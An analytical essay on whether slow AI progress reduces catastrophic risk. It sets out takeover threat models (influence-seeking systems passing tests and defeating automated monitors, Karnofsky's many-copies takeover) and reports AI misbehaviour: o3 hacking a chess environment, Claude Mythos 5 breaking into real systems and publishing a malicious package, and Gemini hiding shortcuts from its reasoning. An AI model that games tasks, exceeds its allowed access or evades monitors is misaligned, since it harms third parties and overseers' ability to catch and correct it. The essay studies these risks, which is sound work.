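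Other measures also conflict with the loss data. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of AI capability, the ECI and the MCI, show no comparable break in trend. METR hypothesized on 5 December that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out when he published his company's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. So AI progress in 2026 was fast on nearly any measure,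 but it is much less clear whether AI had started to speed up its own development.

The Trump administration changed its tone before any of these figures came out. Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, but in May 2026 Platformer reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models, and the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access to its Mythos model from about 50 companies to about 120. The reason was Mythos's ability to break into software. That ability probably did more to counter the slowdown argument in Washington than any of the replies from 2025.

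Informed people still disagree about how fast AI will advance. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at only about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

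The slowdown argument still matters after the events of 2026, because Erdil could be right, and if gw is right about OpenAI, the loss curve may soon look disappointing again. Officials who infer "no serious risk" from "no fast takeoff" would then have the same reason to relax as in August 2025. The replies that relied on rapid progress would not help, because they contain no argument against that inference. Erdil's forecast implies about an 80% chance that the world reaches 2029 without such an explosion, and most of the 2025 replies barely cover how dangerous those years would be.

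## How could misaligned AI cause catastrophe without a fast takeoff?

Erdil's forecast allows for years in which AI is powerful and widely used but has not set off an intelligence explosion. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described two ways such a world could go wrong. Both assume that people fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want (intent alignment). He called fast takeoff "a key risk factor" but wrote that he would be scared even if people had several years. In a fast enough takeoff, he expected much the same problems to arise inside a single AI lab instead of across the world.

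### Part I: AI optimises what people can measure

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work, and send more of those. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning searches a huge number of possible actions for ones that score well, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but helping him decide well only a little easier. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising someone's wealth on paper and giving them real control over resources.

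In one of his examples, a city uses AI to reduce complaints about the police and make residents feel safer. The AI presumably begins by preventing crime, but eventually it gets better numbers by hiding the police's failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating or coercing residents.

For a while, people notice such tricks, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, people can no longer keep up, so they hand the job of correcting AI to more AI, which is also trained on something measurable. Reformers then face millions of systems all optimising for simple targets, and a country that stops using them falls behind economically and militarily. Humans eventually lose the ability to steer their society, though everyone may never agree at any one time that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for some time.

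Some readers doubted that AI would make these problems worse. In the comments on Christiano's post, Tobias Baumann noted that human organisations also chase whatever is easy to measure, and that people can usually limit the harm. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI in general need not be biased towards what is easy to measure. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, somewhat expected Part I to solve itself because AI could also improve human reasoning. This objection is harder to answer because the story requires AI's ability to produce good-looking results to improve faster than its ability to help people check them. Christiano gave a reason to expect this but did not estimate the size of the gap.

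There is good evidence for the first step. In 2025 Palisade Research told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. It sometimes did this by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. But the later steps of Part I depend on tricks that people cannot catch, unlike this kind of cheating, which is visible to anyone who inspects the file.

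### Part II: training favours systems that seek influence

In Part I, AI pursues bad targets that people set. In Part II, some AI systems try to expand their own influence. Some readers misunderstood "influence", and Christiano later explained that he meant control in a broad sense, including of the military.

Training tries many policies, which are ways of turning inputs into actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will score well if it understands the world well enough, because developers will deploy it and give it more to do if it performs well. Developers therefore cannot distinguish it from a policy that pursues the intended goal by looking at the score alone.

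Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One reason for worry is that the intended goal is a narrow target, while many different goals could lead a system to seek influence. According to AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, this is because an agent that wants things to go a certain way has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. Christiano's main worry, however, was that training could select for influence-seeking directly, even if nobody gave the system a goal that called for it.

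Christiano also found it reassuring that training changes policies gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if its grasp of the goal were still imperfect by then, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp would. He considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

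Jan Kulveit suggested that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour. If so, developers could partly suppress it by rewarding efficiency. Researchers are only beginning to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Researchers could use such a method to test Christiano's and Kulveit's arguments rather than rely on intuition.

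If developers give more responsibility to AI systems that seem well behaved, systems that seek influence can best gain it by seeming well behaved. Monitoring works only while the monitor can outthink the system it watches. To monitor AI smarter than themselves, people will have to automate the monitoring, and the automated monitors may seek influence too. Some failures will be visible, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them commit to a real solution.

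Catastrophe comes once people depend so heavily on automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together. Christiano thought it would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems react badly, which puts others in situations unlike those in their training, and more fail. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from behaving well.

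A catastrophe could also happen without obvious destruction. Military leaders might issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would then try to regain control, but might have to rely on other automated systems that also ignore them.

AI systems can fail together without colluding. The Gradient Institute points out that a single unusual input can cause the same error in many similar AI agents at once. To a person monitoring them, the error looks like agreement because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion.

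Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that influence-seeking systems would behave as Christiano described, because the most influential ones would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police each other. He compared the story to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which the world might not recover from but which is very unlikely. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination, and that leaders today hold back because they would gain nothing by a coup. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy among systems about as powerful as countries.

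When Ngo later reread the post, he became less confident in the scenario because it did not say which shocks people could recover from, or whether AI would first need to control armies or basic infrastructure. This is a fair criticism, because Part II is vague about how dangerous systems would take control, though it explains well how they could survive testing.

### How slow are these stories?

Carl Shulman told Christiano that posts like this one misled readers about the ending. Vox, for example, had described Part I as a story about humans becoming irrelevant rather than extinct. Shulman argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so an AI in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome. In his view, the stories end with AI controlling "the means of coercive force", regardless of how they get there.

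Christiano agreed that readers had misunderstood the ending and that robot armies were an important part of Part II. He expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing such a war. He also did not expect killer robots early in Part I. Developers could train AI to act in ways that people would approve of on video, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman asked whether such an AI might tamper with the camera. Christiano thought it might eventually, but that successful tampering would come late because weaker AI systems could catch most attempts early on.

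Shulman also argued that half-aligned outcomes are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, such as manipulation by social media. If they could no longer reverse the damage, they would lose nearly all control. He could imagine an exception in which AI took over the United States and China while Japan's robot army remained under human control, but he generally expected one extreme or the other.

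If Shulman is right, the long drift in Part I would hardly happen. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that partly aligned AI might pursue the wrong aim when asked to solve alignment. Relying on it would then work only if people could check its work, in which case supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place. That seems right, and it means that "fairly aligned" AI would not guarantee a good outcome.

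The drift might also be short by Christiano's own account, because he expected catastrophic AI only shortly before the singularity. He thought the robot takeover would follow the events of Part I, perhaps within about a year, depending on how early things went wrong. He considered the most misleading sentence in Part I to be its last, which imagines humans spreading through the stars alongside AI.

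These stories are therefore only partly "slow". AI spreads gradually through society before people lose control, and no single system has to leap ahead of the rest, but Christiano expected rapid change soon afterwards. The absence of a fast takeoff so far is what we would expect if his stories were right, so it does not count against them. Evidence that takeoff would remain slow throughout would count more against them, because people would have longer to notice the drift and reverse it.

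### Many companies and many copies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote a similar story in which no single system or company is to blame. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), several technology companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it make decisions and deals faster, so the others fall behind. The highly automated companies come to trade mostly with each other and form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Within a few years, robots and software replace nearly all the workers at most of these companies.

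Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, partly because the companies have stopped using human currencies. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

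Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Fixing or closing one company would not stop the production web, because competition would push others to take its place. He also wrote a fast version that takes one to two years, to show that the process does not depend on a particular speed.

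Competition alone cannot explain the ending of Critch's story. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully, compete just as hard and still spend its profits on things people want. Critch's companies behave differently because training has given them opaque objectives that nobody chose, so the story depends on misalignment as well as competition. It also depends on governments missing several years of chances to cooperate. That failure is more plausible in the fast version, where governments have only months.

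Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how AI could win if it did turn against people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argued that it would not need to be superintelligent, because systems with roughly human abilities could win by numbers. His estimate compares the computing power needed to train such a system with the power needed to run it:

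- Training the system takes about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second.
- The computers used for training could therefore supply 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year.

The AI copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which might quickly bring their number into the billions.

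Karnofsky assumed that the AI systems would want to overthrow humanity and would coordinate to do it, and left the reasons to other essays. He expected them to behave well while companies deployed them across the economy, much as oppressed people may avoid an uprising until it has a real chance of success. Meanwhile, the systems could recruit human allies, acquire servers that nobody else can shut down, and break into computer systems. Competition between AI companies might not help, because the outcome in this scenario depends on the combined strength of all the AI systems compared with that of people.

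Limiting the number of copies might not be enough either. If people ran very few copies of a human-level AI, a lot of computing power would be left over, and a single system that broke into enough servers could start copying itself.

This argument doesn't require a sudden jump in intelligence, but it still assumes a sudden jump in the number of AI copies. People would have more time to respond if training became much cheaper relative to running the finished system, or if companies took years to find work for the copies. Karnofsky himself thought speed was important, saying in an interview quoted in Good Ventures' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* that much of the case for planning far ahead relies on the theory that things could move faster than anyone expects.

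The table shows what each story assumes in place of a fast takeoff.

| Story | Wide deployment | Competitive pressure | Weak detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part I | AI helps run companies, police forces and governments | Countries that stop using AI fall behind | The numbers people watch keep improving |
| Part II | Armies and essential services depend on AI | Reducing that dependence is very expensive | Influence-seeking systems pass their tests |
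| Production web | Companies in nearly every industry automate | Cautious companies and countries lose business | Regulators cannot follow the transactions |
| Many copies | Hundreds of millions of copies work across the economy | Companies profit from running more copies | People see early incidents but keep using AI |

All four stories also assume misalignment. Competitive pressure is probably the easiest assumption to accept. The slowdown argument supports it, since Sacks's main evidence was that AI companies kept overtaking one another. Misalignment and weak detection are easier to dispute, and experience with real models now gives some evidence about both.

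### What have real models done?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs and four models. Each model had to break into a computer in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products.

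Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The model needed an email address to open an account and spent much of the run looking for one. At one point it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually found a free email service and published the package, which 15 real systems installed. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

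In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly described the real internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they recklessly pursued the task even when it could cause harm.

Two experiments on Mythos 5 support this conclusion. In one, researchers took the responses the model had received from computer systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the responses likely to have come from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real.

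In the other, researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and gave it stronger signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

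Reminders also wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the researchers had just told it to stay within the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

These results show that a capable model can keep doing harm after it has good reason to stop. They fit Part I better than Part II, because the models were pursuing the task Anthropic had set. Mythos 5 looked for money, but only to complete that task. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

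The absence of concealment is some evidence against Part II. It cannot rule out an influence-seeker, since a clever one would also avoid suspicion, but if both concealment and its absence count as evidence for the theory, the theory cannot be tested. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic did not consider this a large effect.

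The finding also covers only the four incidents. It leaves out a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

The evidence about detection is more worrying. The models were not trying to hide, yet the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself did not discover the fourth incident, from January, until August, and its pre-release tests had not shown that the models could behave this badly.

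Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Part II predicts that AI could defeat automated monitors, but here the model seems to have done so by accident.

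Severe incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe as the four. Small rates matter more when AI is widely used. At one in 23,500, a company running a million similar tasks a day would have about 43 harmful runs. But the model was told to attack a computer in these tasks, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

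Some of the misbehaviour may be easy to prevent. A research model attacked other organisations after its intended target shut down. When Anthropic replayed the run and told the model it could give up without penalty if the test had broken, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target.

Newer models also seem to behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The slowdown argument depends a great deal on whether developers can keep correcting such faults as AI improves.

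An accident at Google shows how an apparent improvement can mislead. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

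If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11.2 to about 46 per 100 original shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less often.

This was a small training run that Google did not use for any product, and it does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. But it demonstrates a basic part of Christiano's argument, that training against visible signs of bad behaviour can remove the signs and leave the behaviour. For this reason, Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Evidence that models are cheating less is therefore more convincing when it is based on what the models did rather than what they wrote. Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4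 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

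## Does gradual progress leave time to correct mistakes?

The best defence of the slowdown argument is that people learn from failures they survive. If AI improves in small steps, developers can find out why one system misbehaved and fix the fault before they build the next, slightly stronger one. The chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff could then be low even if no AI is well aligned at first.

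Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that people will get enough practice. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier (2025) objected that this argument depends on a radical discontinuity, which the book barely defends. If AI progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she wrote, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Today's systems would then resemble later ones closely enough for researchers to learn from them. Collier also pointed out that AI had already spent plenty of time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, a range Yudkowsky had once expected it to cross in almost no time.

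She also noted that developers had fixed some alarming faults. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in a persona called Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and sent him furious messages when it failed. By the time of the review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility of that kind was very rare. But Collier agreed that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 might not work on much more capable ones. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but she was not persuaded.

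### Practice on weaker systems

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied within weeks in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). He went through the book's main claims: that AI will eventually surpass people, that nobody knows how to give it reliable values, that training will not simply make it nice, and that nearly any AI will want power. None of these requires a fast takeoff. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable takes over the world without improving itself very much, and anything like an intelligence explosion comes only afterwards. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose.

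Harms agreed that slow progress helps and supported policies to slow AI down, but argued that retrying an easier task does not give anyone a second attempt at the hard one. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people may learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that could succeed. Harms compared this to astronomers detecting an asteroid shortly before it hits the Earth. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of relevant knowledge, but they get only one chance to deflect it.

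The asteroid comparison rightly separates how much people know from how many attempts they get, but in one respect it understates the difficulty of AI. Practice on a harmless asteroid would be a fair test because an asteroid obeys the same physics whether or not it is heading for the Earth. An AI's behaviour, however, could change once it is able to win, much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2021. Harms also raised this possibility, but he called it a hard question and did not base his argument on it.

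Fixes can also stop working after small changes, without a great leap in ability. One commenter quoted the book's example of chatbots that companies trained, in English, in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users were still getting round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Another commenter imagined a humourless overseer that reads an honest model's thoughts. If the model learns sarcasm, the overseer may not notice that the same words now mean something else. The Portuguese loophole also supports Collier, though, because users found it and no catastrophe followed.

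In a follow-up comment, Collier said it had been inaccurate to treat FOOM as essential to the book's case. She still thought the book needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, because Sable spends a single night thinking and comes up with a plan to escape and take over within months. Defenders of the book answered that Sable was using more of the same general abilities that earlier models had, and that any story of smooth progress must include a first plan that works.

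Collier thought there was a strong argument that people might be fine if progress was gradual, not that they definitely would be. She rejected the certainty in the book's title, but would have agreed with a book that claimed "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

Harms replied that the book does not show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and that he hoped it would persuade readers to treat the danger as extreme. By then the two were much closer in their views than the original review suggested. The exchange offers little support for inferring "no serious risk" from "no fast takeoff", because the critic who argued for gradual progress considers the risk unacceptable.

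Harms and Collier still disagreed about how easily AI could take over. Harms defined the danger as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and Collier objected that this definition assumed the hardest part, the ability to take over. She argued that a system could be much smarter than any human and still lack the data, laboratories or time it would need. The biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could design the biological tools described in takeover scenarios without many slow experiments. She expected a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, including people with help from other AI systems.

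### The "sufficiently critical try"

A commenter on Harms's post went further than Collier and argued that there would never be a single system that people must align on the first try. The commenter expected AI systems to take on more control in waves, while developers release imperfect versions, watch them fail and fix the next ones. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering that makes each generation of humans a little more capable. Enhanced people would gradually fill the important jobs and own more of the world's wealth, but nobody could point to the birth of "the superhuman" who took over.

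Someone else answered that the book's argument depends on a "sufficiently critical try", not on the first AGI, the first superintelligence or any other milestone. A sufficiently critical try means an AI so powerful that people would lose control of the world if they had failed to align it. The argument would fail if people could contain every failure, however capable AI became, because no try would then be critical. It would also fail if a critical try came only after earlier AI systems had helped people become good enough to succeed the first time.

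Speed affects both possibilities, but slow progress alone doesn't guarantee either. The genetic engineering story contains something like a critical point. The commenter granted that enhanced humans would eventually be able to seize power by force if they acted together, and from then on everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Gradual changes can add up to a catastrophe even if no single change is decisive.

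Gradualists have a good reply to this. If many developers build many different systems, a flaw in one need not appear in all of them, and the well-behaved systems could help contain the rest. Another commenter thought this would work only if making an AI safe took almost no extra resources. Otherwise the safe systems would have to compete with misaligned ones that devote no resources to safety, at a time when people could no longer correct either kind. It is uncertain how many resources safety will take, so this objection casts doubt on the reply but doesn't refute it.

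### Twenty small steps

An example with invented numbers shows how much the total risk depends on learning. Suppose developers release twenty systems in turn, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of surviving all twenty is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the total risk is about 18%. If the risk changes over time, the total is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₀), where p₁ is the risk from the first release, and so on. In every case in the table, the first release has a 1% risk.

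| Change in risk from one release to the next | Risk from the 20th release | Total risk over 20 releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | Almost zero | 2% |
| Falls by a tenth | 0.1% | 8% |
| Stays the same | 1% | 18% |
| Grows by a tenth | 6% | 44% |

Small steps do not reduce the risk by themselves, so any benefit has to come from what people do between them. One large step with an 18% chance of disaster is as dangerous as twenty small steps with a 1% chance each.

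More capable systems can do more damage, but experience improves the safeguards. Suppose each release would be 25% more dangerous than the last if the safeguards stayed the same. Experience then has to remove 20% of the danger each time to keep the risk steady (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If it removes 60%, the risk halves with every release (1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5). If it removes only 12%, the risk grows by a tenth (1.25 × 0.88 = 1.1). People who learn from every release can therefore still face a 44% chance of disaster, because capability grows faster than their ability to control it.

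Harms could fairly object that the table spreads the danger too evenly. Suppose instead that the first nineteen systems are too weak to cause an irreversible failure and the twentieth has an 18% chance of causing one. The total risk is the same, but the early record is now misleading. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next release fails by adding one to the number of past failures and dividing by the number of past releases plus two. After nineteen successes that gives 1/21, or about 5%, less than a third of the actual 18%. The rule assumes that the next release is like the earlier ones, which Harms doubts.

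Nobody knows the real numbers. Most people who take comfort from gradual progress seem to be thinking of the cases in the top half of the table, and they need some evidence that people are learning fast enough to correct mistakes in time.

### Can slow adoption contain the danger?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had still done little to raise measured productivity, because owners first had to redesign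 their factories around it.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could safely expand each trial only a little beyond the last.

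Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a badly misaligned system would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, its owner switches it off and the maker redesigns it. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. They also want protections outside the model, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and limits on what each system can access. Their general policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. In slides from a talk on the essay, Narayanan summed up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

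The paperclip example works well for crude faults but less well for Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Christiano's story of a sudden collapse relies heavily on automated armies, so the essay does not cover one of the areas where failures would be hardest to reverse.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from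 19% to 79% in a year. The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

These figures are better evidence about the speed of adoption than about the loss of control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan can still ignore the answer. But the figures do weaken the idea that institutions will delay using AI until they have tested it thoroughly.

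Alexander accepted that audits and monitoring would help while AI was close to human level. He thought that using them against a much more capable system would be like using ordinary computer security against a hostile spy agency. A good password stops most criminals, but a spy agency can find another way in, which is why such agencies also worry about their own staff's loyalty. He wanted to be prepared for a world with "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk.

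Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer him point by point, saying that the two sides mostly talked past each other. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, so neither one weak release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. They also think that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An official who cites them in support of the slowdown argument is therefore using their conclusion without their reasons for it.

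### Where the two sides agreed

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment even for current systems, and they expected AI to remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They therefore argued that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and should not give any of them autonomous control over critical systems or enough power to cause a catastrophe.

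That is hard to reconcile with the April essay's confident claim that faulty systems would fail early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they never relied on testing alone, and the statement endorses control methods that work without alignment. But if evaluations often miss the fault, developers have fewer chances to learn from it before deployment.

The two groups disagreed about "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Kokotajlo's side expects other forms of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would need long experience of the real world. They accept that their framework would have failed if someone built and deployed such a system within a decade.

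Their later statements put more emphasis on the conditions that safety depends on. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. They still prefer resilience to restrictions on AI companies, but they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience "the most neglected component today" and said it must become central. The main protection they recommend is therefore largely missing, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on their view.

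In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. In 2025, he and Kapoor had expected the framework to hold even then, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan has also written on Substack that the need for human involvement is good because it gives people chances to oversee AI. "Full" recursive self-improvement could remove those chances, and he thinks regulating it may be more useful than regulating how much computing power a model uses. On this view, gradual progress is safer because people are still involved, and a company that replaces them with AI loses much of that safety advantage.

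### What learning requires

Having more time helps people correct mistakes only if they notice a failure and trace it to its cause, and if someone has a strong reason to act and can withdraw or limit the system. The cases that the two sides cite meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Case | Clear failure and cause | Strong reason to act | Ability to withdraw or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
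| Flash Crash of 2010 | Fairly clear | Yes | Yes, through new curbs on trading |
| Cruise's self-driving cars | Yes | Yes, since regulators can revoke a licence | Yes |
| Social media feeds | No, researchers still dispute the harm | Weak, because rivals compete for attention | Possible, but regulators moved slowly |
| Grok's "MechaHitler" episode | Yes | Only briefly | Yes, but the chatbot soon returned |
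| AI models that cheat on tasks | Yes, before release | Not strong enough to delay release | Yes, but companies released them anyway |

The 2010 Flash Crash and Cruise's self-driving cars are the best evidence for gradualism. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated trading played a part in the crash, and new safeguards followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, which helped Waymo pull ahead. In both cases the harm was sudden and easy to connect to a product.

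People who argue that gradual progress leaves time to correct mistakes give a counterexample themselves, social media. It spread without anything like a fast takeoff, yet society learned very little from it in time. Researchers still disagree about how much damage recommendation algorithms do, and competition from TikTok led other platforms to rely on them more. Many harms from AI could follow the same pattern.

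The episode with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, is more ambiguous. In 2025 an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and write abuse for hours. The company took it down quickly and no lasting catastrophe followed, as gradualists would expect. But as Alexander noted, it was soon back, and millions of people went on trusting it for facts. The company could easily withdraw the system but had little reason to keep it offline for long.

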